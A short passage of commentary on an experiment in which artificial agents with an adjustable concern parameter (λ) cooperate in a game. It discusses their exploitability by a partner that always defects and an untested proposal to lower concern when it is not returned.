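The experiment gives some support to the idea that good conduct doesn't need feeling, since a number in a formula was enough to make these agents cooperate. But cooperating is only part of behaving well. An agent with λ at .6 also cooperated with a partner that always defected, even though it had learned to predict the defections almost perfectly. It got 0 points a round while the partner got 5. As the table shows, an agent needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because it gives up fewer points and the partner gains more.

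People usually have some protection against this, such as resentment or a sense of fairness. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the agent lower λ when its partner seems to show no concern in return, but haven't tested this. The agent would then depend on judging its partner correctly. If it expected selfishness from everyone, it would treat people much as a cynical Machiavellian does.
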